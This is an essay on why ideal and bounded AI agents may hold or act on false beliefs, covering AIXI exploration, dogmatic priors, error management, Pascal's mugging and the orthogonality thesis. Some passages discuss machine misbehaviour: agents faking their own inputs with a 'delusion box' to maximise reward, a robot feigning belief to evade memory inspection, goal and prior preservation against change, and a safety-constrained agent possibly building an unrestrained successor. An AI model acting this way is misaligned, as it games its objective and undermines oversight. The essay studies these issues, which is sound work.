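Researchers have proposed several ways to make an ideal agent explore. In one, Thompson sampling, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current credences, acts for a while as if that environment were real, then draws again. The robot with the charm would draw hell 91 per cent of the time and keep the charm on. Sooner or later it would draw an environment in which taking the charm off is better, and take it off. The chance of drawing hell 50 times in a row is less than one per cent. Leike proves that with this method an agent's expected performance approaches the best still possible in any computable environment.

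Knowledge-seeking agents choose actions for the information they expect to gain, not for reward. BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, normally maximises reward, but whenever it expects to learn enough, it spends a period exploring as a knowledge-seeking agent would. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) explains that these periods become rarer because, under suitable priors, there is only a finite amount of information to gain.

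An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis it still takes seriously. It would ignore the threat of hell as long as another such hypothesis predicted more reward without the charm. Cohen and colleagues report that optimism has weaker guarantees, which hold only in a restricted set of environments.

The simplest remedy is to act at random occasionally. If the agent does so less and less often, it may miss features of the environment that appear very rarely, so Kim and Lee's agent explores at a constant rate. It has no model of its environment and only predicts how much reward will follow each action. Kim and Lee prove that it eventually comes within any chosen distance of the best possible value if the truth is among the hypotheses it uses for those predictions. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowed shortfall of 0.1, the proof holds if the agent takes one action in 10,000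 at random. A robot that explored at this rate and could either wear the charm or leave it off would leave it off by chance about once in 20,000 attempts.

All these remedies are dangerous where some mistakes cannot be undone. Leike gives an example in which one action leads to a reward of 1 for ever and the other to a reward of 0 for ever. If the agent has no evidence about which is which, no policy can do well in both possible worlds. Under the standard guarantees, an agent that has fallen into such a trap also counts as performing optimally, because no other policy would do better from there.

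Cohen and colleagues prove a more alarming result about agents that are certain to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment. If no course of action gives nearly the maximum reward forever, such an agent must keep trying everything, because something it has neglected might turn out to be better. They show that every event the agent could cause will, with probability 1, either happen or become impossible for it to cause. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

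The exploration that frees an agent from every superstition also makes it test every real danger. Suppose one robot believes that taking off a charm will ruin it, another believes that walking off a cliff will, and neither has tried. If the second robot has studied physics, it has good evidence for its belief and doesn't need to experiment. But an agent that has to be sure of performing well in every computable world can't rely on that evidence, because in some of those worlds the physics changes at the edge of that cliff.

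Exploration is much safer if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Leike proves that under this condition, and with suitable discounting, Thompson sampling's average loss per step approaches zero. Many results in reinforcement learning make a similar assumption, that the agent can reach every state from every other. An agent that considers only such worlds assigns zero prior probability to a permanent hell, so the dogmatic construction does not work on it. But a real robot can fall off a cliff, and such an agent would assume it could recover.

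### Agents built to fear the unfamiliar

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as the world's responses, and that share the world with other such agents. They prove that, under certain conditions, each agent's behaviour is close to the best response given that agent's beliefs. As with Fudenberg and Levine's players, an agent can meet this standard even when some of its beliefs are false.

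Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the fear of departures as a safety device. Their agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers give it a prior in which the reward might also be a large negative number, −L. After a long period of good rewards, the agent becomes confident that familiar situations are safe. But it can't rule out that something new will bring −L forever, and it has little to gain by finding out. When the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor (a person or another program) takes over.

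Suppose L is 1,000. If the agent sees a 0.2 per cent chance of lasting disaster, its expected value is at most 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 1,000, or about −1, and the mentor steps in. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never bring about an event that a sufficiently short program could recognise unless a mentor has done so first. The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, with a probability of 10 per cent at step 1,000 and one per cent at step one million. These periods of mentor control let the agent learn to do at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step.

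In effect, the designers have given the agent an unfounded fear because they expect it to behave better with one. The fear is mild, since the agent only needs to assign a small probability to a very large loss. Unlike the robot with the charm, this agent has someone else to try new things for it. But because it can't tell good novelties from bad ones, it will avoid harmless actions that no mentor has taken, and it can't achieve a recognisably superhuman result if none of its mentors can. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without the same restraint.

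### Machines that cannot compute the ideal answer

Nobody can build AIXI, because calculating its forecasts exactly requires determining which programs will never produce another digit, and no general method can do that. Practical work therefore depends on approximations, as *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes. Leike shows that a program could keep revising its choice of action and eventually settle on one as close to optimal as anyone likes. But the program might never be able to detect that it had settled, and a robot can't wait for that before acting.

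Hutter designed a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs below a certain length and running time, and it uses a program only after finding a proof that the program never overestimates the reward it will earn. Leike found that this version can fail in the same ways as AIXI and in one more. He describes a programming language whose machine searches for a contradiction in arithmetic while it runs each program, and would output an impossibly high reward estimate if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the language works normally. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent can never prove that any program's estimates are safe from this error, and it has no approved programs to use.

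Every real machine falls short of AIXI, so designers need a standard that a real machine can meet. Bounded optimality is one, because it compares a program only with others that could run on the same machine. It applies to the program's average results, with calculation time taken into account, rather than to each belief or decision. A boundedly optimal program can therefore have false beliefs that its own evidence contradicts.

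Suppose a robot looks after a conveyor belt. In four stoppages out of five, the robot's latest adjustment is the cause, and undoing it restarts the belt. In the fifth, a worn bearing has overheated. The bearing cools while the robot undoes its latest adjustment, so the belt restarts anyway and the robot records another success. Each neglected bearing later causes the loss of 20 minutes of work. The robot's temperature records would reveal a bad bearing every time, but the belt can't run during the five minutes it takes to analyse them.

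The robot loses an average of four minutes per stoppage (0.2 × 20) without the analysis and five minutes with it. If these are the only losses, the better program never checks the records and always attributes the stoppage to the latest adjustment. It will attribute about 200 of every thousand stoppages to a harmless adjustment.

These errors all go in the same direction, so they do not cancel out. The robot blames too many of its own recent actions and never blames a bearing. A shortcut saves time by ignoring some feature of the situation, so it goes wrong whenever that feature matters, usually in the same way each time. More experience does not help if the robot uses the same shortcut on every new case, and neither does adding more robots that all run the same program.

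Whether the robot is irrational depends on the test. It has chosen the best means to its goal, so it is instrumentally rational. It would also be epistemically rational if it were 80 per cent confident in each diagnosis and had no other evidence. But it has the temperature records, and in the bearing cases they show that the adjustment was harmless, so its belief about the cause is a superstition in the strict sense. The principle that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do would not excuse the robot, because it could analyse the records, even though doing so isn't worth the time.

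If a faster processor could finish the analysis in three minutes, the better program would include it and the false diagnoses would stop. Superstitions of this kind should therefore become rarer as computers get faster, at least where the machine already has the evidence it needs. More computing power would not help with the dogmatic prior, because AIXI already has unlimited computing power and correctly calculates from that prior that it should leave the charm on.

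## From 2006: when it pays to act on a belief the evidence does not support

The conveyor-belt robot has a false belief because checking it would take too many resources. An agent can also do well by acting on a claim it thinks is improbable. A hiker who sees a curved shape in the grass may jump back even though he thinks it is probably a stick. He acts as if it were a snake without believing that it is one, and this need not be irrational. Philosophers disagree much more about whether he could rationally *believe* it was a snake on the grounds that the belief would keep him safe.

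### How small a chance is worth acting on

Suppose an action costs c whether or not some claim is true, and brings a benefit b if it is true. An agent that gives the claim a probability of p should act when

$$p\,b > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > c/b.$$

If jumping back uses one unit of the hiker's energy and a bite would make him lose 50, he should jump whenever the chance of a snake is above 2 per cent. Say he meets 100 such shapes and four are snakes. If he jumps every time, he is mistaken 96 times but uses only 100 units, whereas if he never jumps, he is mistaken only four times but loses 200.

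Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, use this reasoning to explain many biases in human judgement. According to their error management theory, natural selection favours a bias towards whichever error has usually done less harm. For example, people judge a sound that is getting louder to be closer than an equally distant one that is fading, and being ready too early for an approaching object is better than being ready too late. The bias can also run towards disbelief. If a woman would lose 5 units by rejecting a man who would have stayed to raise their child, and 30 by accepting one who leaves, she should accept him only if she is more than 86 per cent sure that he will stay.

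In their snake example, one shape in ten is a snake and a bite is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. They say the animal should then treat a shape as a snake even when, given the evidence, a stick is over five times more likely. This understates their case, because the factor of five measures only how much better the evidence fits a stick. Sticks are also nine times as common to begin with, so the animal should act even when a stick is nearly 50 times as likely as a snake.

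The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko applied the same inequality to superstition in 2009. Mills (2011), in *Evolutionary reasons for believing in luck*, describes their example of a mouse that dives underground when it hears a rustle, because the rustle might be a cat. It also dives when the wind moves a branch, because it can't tell the two sounds apart. If half of all rustles come from branches and the mouse could recognise them effortlessly, it would do better to ignore them. Foster and Kokko showed that selection can favour a response to events that never have the supposed cause, if the animal has to group them with events that sometimes do. They expected mistaken responses to be most common when the real link is weak to moderate, because the response is usually correct when the link is strong and does more harm than good when the link is very weak.

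Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt (2011) added learning to the model. Their animal faces the two-armed bandit problem, and they counted choosing the less profitable arm as superstition, according to *Evolution of superstition* (2011), a colleague's blog post. They found superstition more likely when the animal gives up little compared with the benefit it expects, and when its prior favours the superstition.

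An ideal reasoner may keep a cheap ritual for life, though it will investigate an expensive one. Suppose a robot rents a charm that it thinks is equally likely to add 10 coins to its earnings on every attempt or to do nothing. It has 100 attempts left, and ten attempts without the charm would show whether it works. If the rent is half a coin per attempt, the test costs the robot 45 coins in expected earnings after rent (10 × (5 − 0.5)) and saves only 22.5 in expected rent (0.5 × 0.5 × 90), so it goes on renting and never finds out. If the rent is 4 coins, the test costs 10 and saves 180, so the robot runs it.

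More opportunities to learn do not always reduce superstition. Mills reports that Abbott and Sherratt found that long experience tends to make people who began by believing in a charm lose that belief, but can convert people who began by doubting it. Presumably a doubter with many trials ahead has more reason to try the charm, and some who try it will have a run of luck.

### Caution without false belief

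None of these animals needs to believe anything false. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, point out that people look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure it is empty. They believe that a car *might* be coming, and that belief is true even if the road is empty. If they had to bet their lives on whether a car was coming, either mistake would kill them, so they would bet that the road was empty.

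McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, trace the confusion to a definition. Haselton and Nettle count a person as adopting a belief if he behaves or reasons as if it were true, so by this definition the hiker who jumps believes there is a snake. McKay and Efferson's counterexample is George Clooney in a bar. Suppose he knows that 2 per cent of women would welcome his advances, and a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap that a 1 per cent chance of success would justify an approach. He approaches every woman he meets and gets slapped 98 per cent of the time, but he has judged his chances correctly.

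This makes it hard to infer beliefs from behaviour, even in the laboratory. In an experiment by Wilke and Barrett, people guessed whether the next item in a random series would be a hit or a miss, and they guessed as if the series had streaks. But every correct guess earned the same amount, so no strategy did better than any other. As McKay and Efferson note, someone who knew that the series was random would have lost nothing by guessing in streaks. Pigeons, too, can be better judges than their rituals suggest. Mills reports that in 1977 Peter Killeen tested whether pigeons could tell if they had caused an event, and they did as well as humans.

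When an accurate belief is available, it serves an agent better, because the agent uses the same belief for several decisions. Suppose the hiker could pay a snake catcher 10 units to deal with the shape, which is worth doing only if the chance of a snake is above 20 per cent. A hiker who correctly puts the chance at 4 per cent and one who has convinced himself it is 50 per cent will both jump back, but the second will also pay 10 units to avoid an expected loss of 2.

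A false belief can benefit an agent if something prevents it from having the accurate one or from using it properly. McKay and Efferson suggest that the brain circuits for exact Bayesian reasoning might require too many resources, and Johnson et al. (2013) likewise present biases as the best way to manage errors under cognitive constraints. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) simulates agents in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. The agents act selfishly on their beliefs about the payoffs, and those beliefs can evolve. Some come to cooperate because they wrongly believe that cooperating is better for them. They need the delusion because their selfish rule for choosing is fixed. In *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief*, a reply to their critics, McKay and Dennett say it is still unsettled whether real minds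 can deceive themselves more easily than they can adjust their rules for choosing.

A machine's designer can usually keep belief separate from action by training the machine to estimate probabilities accurately and then choosing a threshold for action. But it is easy to mix the two. If engineers train a network to recognise snakes and penalise each missed snake 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the network learns to output about 0.5 for shapes that are snakes only 2 per cent of the time. That output works as a signal to jump, but a second program that read it as a probability would put the chance of a snake at about 50 per cent instead of 2.

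### Pascal's wager

Under the threshold rule, a large enough possible benefit justifies acting on almost any belief. The most famous case is Blaise Pascal's wager, published in 1670. If you live as a believer, you gain eternal happiness if God exists and lose little if he doesn't. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so on this reasoning even a convinced sceptic should live as a believer. McKay and Dennett call the wager perhaps the quintessential statement of error management logic.

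People sometimes suggest that an AI would serve a religion for this reason, since a careful reasoner could never be certain that the religion was false. This would require the AI's goals to give infinite weight to something the religion promises. A machine whose only goal is to deliver parcels would place no value on heaven, though a promise of infinitely many deliveries might persuade it. The AI would also have to choose a religion, and it couldn't rule out a god who rewards doubters, perhaps infinitely, and punishes people who worship for profit. Even with a single religion, worshipping would have no higher expected value than tossing a coin to decide whether to worship, because half of infinity is infinity. An AI that took infinite values seriously would therefore be more likely to find all its options equally good than to choose worship.

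### Pascal's mugging

A finite reward can cause a similar problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the first example in a 2007 blog post. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* explains that in his example, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless his victim pays.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and claims to have magical powers. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, who values days in proportion to their number, without limit. Pascal gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion to the mugger's having such powers and keeping his word. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain is

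$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ quadrillion}}{10 \text{ quadrillion}} - 1 = 99 \text{ days},$$

and Pascal hands over the wallet. He still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. His beliefs are as sceptical as anyone could ask, though from the outside he looks like the most gullible man in Paris.

The mugger succeeds because Pascal names a probability before the mugger names a reward. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) points to an earlier passage in the dialogue where Pascal thinks the mugger might just repay 100 livres but is much less likely to repay 20,000, and the mugger doesn't object. If the probability always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise would be large enough. But Pascal would need a reason to think it falls that fast, and Solomonoff's universal prior doesn't provide one, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. A program of a few hundred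 bits can specify 10 to the power of a googol. A 300-bit hypothesis has a weight of about 10⁻⁹⁰, which is far too large to offset a reward of that size.

Bounded utility stops the mugger completely. If no amount of happiness is worth more to Pascal than a million days are now, the most he can expect from the deal is a ten-billionth of a day. AIXI is safe for the same reason, because its rewards are bounded. The drawback is that an agent close to its limit cares very little about gaining more. Suppose each further million happy days is worth half as much as the million before. After 10 million days, the agent has just over 99.9 per cent of all the value it could ever have, so it would refuse to risk them on a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, even if the prize were a trillion trillion days. This might be acceptable in someone thinking about his own life, but it is harder to accept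 if the days belong to other people, because the agent would barely care whether they got them.

Another proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but any threshold looks arbitrary. Small risks also add up. Suppose a robot ignores anything less likely than one in a million, and has a one in 10 million chance of being destroyed each time it crosses a railway without looking. It will never look, and after 10 million crossings it has a 63 per cent chance of having been hit. According to the EA Forum, people do not usually think of voting as a mugging, although one vote has a tiny chance of deciding an election. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* extends the problem to a mugger who wants a free pint and claims no magic. He relies on plausible facts about how long humanity might last, and on the tiny chance that any everyday action might affect its future.

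The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty on large claims. Under his proposal, a claim that one person's choice decides the fate of N people should have a prior of about 1/N or less, because hardly anyone could be in that position. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could penalise a hypothesis even when it is probable enough to take into account. Suppose an astronomer calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth unless she raises the alarm, and that 10 quadrillion people will live in the future if it misses. The penalty gives her claim a prior of about one in 10 quadrillion, so she would need evidence of about 10 quadrillion to one to reach even odds. Her telescope can't provide evidence that strong, because the chance that it is faulty is far greater than one in 10 quadrillion.

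Some replies deal with only part of the problem. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* accepts that a policy of ignoring all blackmail answers a mugger who makes threats, but not Bostrom's mugger, who only makes an offer. Another reply borrows the objection about rival gods and says that, for all Pascal knows, a different stranger will reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet. This works only if the two chances cancel almost exactly, and the mugger's word might count as very slight evidence for his own story. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility, and the two discuss how far this would protect him from future muggers.

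Bounded utility seems the least bad of these for a machine, because a designer can specify it exactly and it doesn't change the machine's beliefs. But it doesn't protect against every absurd threat. The robot with the dogmatic prior also had bounded rewards, and it obeyed because it believed hell was probable.

### Whether usefulness is a reason to believe

Pascal wanted his readers to believe, as well as to behave like believers. He imagined a reader who accepted the argument but could not believe, and advised him to take holy water and have masses said, as other converts had done, until belief came. This advice raises the harder question, because a person who follows it sets out to acquire a belief for its benefits.

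W. K. Clifford, an English mathematician, argued in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He described a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship but talks himself out of them, sends it to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had.

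William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, replied in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He thought people may let their hopes decide when a choice is important and unavoidable and the evidence can't settle it. Refusing to believe until the evidence comes in is also a choice, and it risks missing a truth. He also argued that faith in a result can help bring it about. In an earlier essay, he imagined a climber who has to leap across a chasm and is more likely to make it if he is confident.

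The climber doesn't need a false belief, though. Suppose he has an 80 per cent chance if he is 80 per cent confident, and a 50 per cent chance if he is 50 per cent confident. Either degree of confidence would be accurate once he had it, so he can pick the more useful one without going against the evidence. James and Clifford would have a real disagreement about a climber who had to be 99 per cent confident to get his 80 per cent chance.

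Some philosophers had proposed that believing what the evidence supports is just an effective means to the goal of having true beliefs. In *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003), Thomas Kelly replied that people often lack that goal. A man on his way to see a film may prefer not to know how it ends. If someone tells him anyway, he has strong reason to believe it, even though the belief serves none of his goals and spoils the film for him. So epistemic reasons don't depend on what a person wants. A machine's evidence would likewise bear on what it should believe, whether or not its designers had given it an interest in truth.

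Susanna Rinard, a contemporary defender of pragmatism about belief, argues in *No Exception for Belief* (2017) that a belief is rational or irrational in the same way as anything else about a person. If wearing a raincoat is rational when it has the best expected results, then holding a belief is rational under the same condition. On this view, an agent that would gain enough from believing in a charm ought to believe in it, and no separate epistemic standard makes that belief irrational.

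Critics answer that nobody can believe for such reasons. If someone offers you a million coins to believe that the number of stars is even, you may badly want to believe it, but the offer doesn't help you decide whether it is true. Nishi Shah argued in 2006 that asking whether to believe something always turns into asking whether it is true, and that only evidence is relevant to that question. In *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019), Rinard conceded for the sake of argument that belief without evidence is impossible. She replied that a person can still believe for a practical reason by using evidence to produce the belief, as Pascal's reader might by spending time among believers.

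A machine that could edit its own memory might need no such detour. It could set its stored credence in the charm to 0.99 and collect the million coins. This would remove the objection that an agent *can't* believe for a reward, but not the other common objection, that a reward is a reason to *cause* a belief and no reason to think the belief true. Of the two tests applied to the gambler, the machine passes the instrumental one when it makes the edit and fails the epistemic one afterwards. Pragmatists and their critics can agree on both results, and much of their remaining disagreement is about which test should define "rational" when the two conflict.

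### Believing and pretending

A machine that can act on any policy seldom needs to give itself a false belief. It can leap a chasm without hesitating while it thinks its chances are even, unless its designer has made its movements depend on its confidence. If people reward it for a belief, it can claim to hold the belief and still use its real opinion to make decisions. A false belief would only add mistakes, which is part of the case for Steve Omohundro's prediction that machines will improve their own reasoning.

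The calculation changes if others can read a robot's internal states. Suppose a temple pays each robot 100 coins a year for sincerely believing in its charm. A believer wastes 30 coins a year on renting charms, so it ends up with 70. A pretender rents none, but the temple inspects its memory and pays it nothing if it is caught, which happens with probability q. The pretender's expected income is 100(1 − q), which is less than 70 when q is above 0.3. Above that threshold, a robot that cares only about coins should make itself believe, provided the false belief causes no other losses. It would also have to protect the belief from contrary evidence, or it would soon reason its way back to the truth and lose the payment.

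People can partly read one another too, through faces and voices, and McKay and Dennett suggest that this could make some false beliefs adaptive. If two tennis players each expect to win, at least one is mistaken, but his false belief may make him confident, so that he can signal confidence honestly.

A machine that others can read also has an alternative to false belief that people lack. Suppose two delivery robots meet on a narrow bridge and one has to reverse. If one falsely believed its reverse gear was broken, it would refuse to reverse, and the other, reading this belief, would give way. But the first robot could get the same result, and keep its beliefs accurate, by showing the other a rule in its program against reversing. Two robots with this rule would block each other indefinitely, as would two with the false belief. The false belief is therefore worth having only where others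 care about the belief itself, as the temple does, and not just about what the machine will do.

### The delusion box

An agent can also interfere with its own evidence. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its inputs as it likes. The reinforcement-learning agent uses it. LessWrong's *delusion box* explains that this agent's utility depends only on its inputs, so it will replace them with whatever signals maximum reward if it can, regardless of what happens outside.

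Suppose a robot earns one point for each delivered parcel its camera counts, and it can deliver ten an hour. If it tapes a picture of 1,000 delivered parcels over the lens, it expects 1,000 points an hour, so it tapes the picture there. After that, only damage to itself can reduce its score. Ring and Orseau conclude that, under reasonable circumstances, a reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose sole task is to survive.

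They compared it with three other agents. One seeks inputs that show it has reached a goal, and it can use the box to fake them. Another tries to predict its inputs correctly, and the box lets it make them trivially easy to predict. Only the third, which seeks knowledge, behaved completely as they expected. It has little reason to use the box, because it learns nothing about the world from signals it has written itself.

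Despite the name, the robot with the tape is not deluded. It chose the tape because it correctly predicted what the camera would show, and it knows the parcels are still in the van. A robot would be deceived if somebody else taped up the picture and it concluded that it had delivered 1,000 parcels. If the first robot also erased its memory of the tape, its later self would be deceived too. Even with its memory intact, the tape would keep it from seeing a fire in the van. Corrupting one's inputs is therefore different from holding a superstition, though it can lead to false beliefs later.

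*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* favours defining an agent's utility on its model of the world rather than on its inputs. A robot that wants parcels delivered, and judges its options by that model, can see that the tape delivers none. For the same reason, it would refuse to write into its memory that the parcels had already arrived. But it now depends on the model being accurate. If an agent's model represents a pistol as a hair dryer, the agent may shoot itself in the head while trying to dry its hair.

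## From 2008: whether a rational machine can have absurd goals

A machine that wrongly believes in lucky charms will waste money on them, whatever it wants the money for. False beliefs get in the way of most goals, so a capable machine usually has a reason to find and correct them, unless someone rewards it for keeping them. It has no such reason to correct its final goals, because it judges any change to them by the goals it already has. Many writers on AI therefore expect very intelligent machines to have accurate beliefs but possibly absurd goals. Their claim about goals is well supported if "intelligent" means good at getting what one wants, but their claim about beliefs needs more qualification than it usually gets.

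### Why a machine might mend its beliefs and keep its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in a lecture in March 2008, and posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He considered a machine that can rewrite its own program. Any improvement will help it for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to look for weaknesses. For example, it might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it pays ten coins for each trip to a city it prefers, after three trips it is back where it started and 30 coins poorer. A machine that studies its own program can look for all its weaknesses, whereas rivals and natural selection put pressure only on those that someone is already exploiting. If the repairs take few enough resources, Omohundro argued, the machine will come to behave like the rational agent of economic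 theory, which maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule.

The same machine would protect its goals. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If an accident or an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would go on to destroy what it now values, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change. He allowed that an agent might still change its goal if the goal refers to the agent's own stored goal, if storing it takes too much memory, or if adopting a taste for revenge and letting others see it would deter attacks.

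This argument doesn't show that a rational agent would avoid superstition, because circular preferences are a kind of incoherence, and a coherent agent can still be superstitious, like the astrologer who was sure about Jupiter. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) also doubts that an agent would remove all its incoherence. An agent that never meets a bookmaker who can exploit its incoherent beliefs loses little by keeping some of them, and saves the effort of fixing them. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then, having less need to think, digests part of its own brain. Similarly, a machine that only wants to count grains of sand has no reason to investigate its belief that comets foretell the deaths of kings.

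A machine also has to judge a proposed change to its beliefs by the beliefs it has now. Suppose someone offers the robot with the dogmatic prior a more sensible one. The robot can foresee that with the new prior it would take off its charm. It currently gives a probability of 0.91 to lasting punishment for doing that, so it expects at most 0.09 successes per attempt if it accepts the change, compared with 0.3 if it keeps its prior. It refuses, protecting its prior as the book lover protects its love of books. Evidence can change an agent's beliefs but not the prior it started from, so a superstition that comes from the prior can be as secure as a final goal.

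### Intelligence without sensible goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He imagined machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. He thought such machines would be easier to build than machines with human-like values.

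Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers would not call an agent fully rational unless its goals were also sensible. He wanted to predict what machines would do, and a machine that is very good at planning could turn everything into paperclips whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

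Armstrong says in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and one whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe could not function. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents could exist with almost any goal that is reasonably simple and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

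Armstrong's main argument is that denying this thesis has implausible consequences. If a highly intelligent machine could not have some goal, then a society that badly wanted to build an efficient machine with that goal would have to fail, even with a million years and vast resources. No course of training or evolution could produce such a machine either. AIXI, a theoretical agent that pursues whatever its reward signal measures, supports Armstrong's view. But he has argued only that these machines are possible. A real machine's likely goals depend on how people build it, and Armstrong treats the thesis mainly as a warning to designers that intelligence alone will not give a machine good goals.

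### From Hume to future Tuesdays

The thesis resembles a view that David Hume put forward in 1739. Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. The belief that it is raining, for example, makes you take an umbrella only if you also want to stay dry. He also held that reason cannot condemn a desire in itself, so it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He allowed people to call a desire unreasonable when it rests on belief in something that does not exist, or when they choose means that will not satisfy it. Even then, he thought that, strictly speaking, the judgement that went with the desire was unreasonable, not the desire.

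In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a preference he thought irrational in itself. He imagined a man who cares equally about his pleasures and pains on all future days except Tuesdays. During a Tuesday the man cares about what he is feeling, like anyone else, but when he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays and knows that the pain will hurt. Bostrom takes no position on whether this preference is irrational, because the orthogonality thesis requires only that the man could still be extremely good at planning.

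The man can be exploited, though. On Monday he would pay a coin to swap a slight toothache on Wednesday for an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay much more to swap back. If Omohundro is right, a machine with the same preferences would want to remove this conflict. But its present preferences would lead it to do so by making its later selves indifferent to pain during Tuesdays as well, which would leave it consistent but just as odd.

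In 2009 Sharon Street defended a consistent version of the man, whom she called Indy. A critical blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), summarises her argument. Indy doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays, even while he feels it. Street thought he looks much less irrational once we picture him in detail, because he seems as detached from his pain as a Buddhist monk on hot coals, and so doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way.

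The post replies that Indy then has an ordinary preference for having pain on days when it will not make him suffer. To isolate the strange preference, the post describes a case in which Indy must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will cause whichever he chooses, if necessary by making him think Tuesday is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. The post concludes that if he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

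This is a good reply to Street's description of Indy, but its last step relies on an intuition that a follower of Hume can reject. Machines make Street's conclusion easier to accept in one way, because they don't need Indy's detachment. A designer could write a goal that assigns zero badness to any damage that happens on a Tuesday. The machine would plan accordingly, though its beliefs about damage would be the same for every day of the week.

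Reason favours simplicity in hypotheses but not in final goals, so an exception for Tuesdays isn't irrational just because it is complicated. An agent gives a simple hypothesis a higher prior because it uses the hypothesis to predict what will happen, and it doesn't use a final goal that way. If simplicity did decide between goals, making paperclips would rank above almost everything that people care about.

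### Whether intelligence includes judging one's own goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis in Bostrom's sense of "intelligence" but object to one argument built on it. Some writers combine the thesis with the claim that superintelligent machines would escape human control, and conclude that such machines threaten human survival. Müller and Cannon reply that the thesis and the claim use "intelligence" in different senses. A chess program that only looks for good moves has no information about anything outside the board and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about more than the game and work out, for instance, that it could play better if it took over the electricity supply. They ask why a program that could do this couldn't also question whether winning at chess matters.

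They imagine a vastly improved Go program that works out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. They see no good reason why it couldn't also think, "Some things are more important than me winning at Go."

The program could think that something matters more than Go and still not act on that thought. To decide what matters, it needs a standard, and by its present standard only Go matters. Müller and Cannon anticipate replies like this, including that no goal is better than any other, or that a machine could see what is right without caring about it. They say that anyone who relies on such an assumption has to state and defend it, and that humans do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result.

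Humans, however, have many goals, some of them inconsistent, so they can criticise one in the light of the others. Bostrom adds that people often don't know precisely what their final goals are, in which case some apparent changes of goal may be discoveries about goals they already had. A machine could change in these ways if its goals were inconsistent or imprecise, but not if it had one exactly specified goal. The designers of a machine that could change might not be able to predict which goals it would end up with.

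Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, have a more direct objection. *Superintelligence 9*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's later book, quotes the philosopher John Danaher, who calls it the motivating belief objection. If understanding a moral fact necessarily motivates an agent to act on it, and more intelligent agents understand more facts, then a sufficiently intelligent machine would act morally. Realists can add that such a machine would surely master calculus, and that if it can grasp abstract truths about numbers, it should be able to grasp that suffering is bad and paperclips are not worth pursuing.

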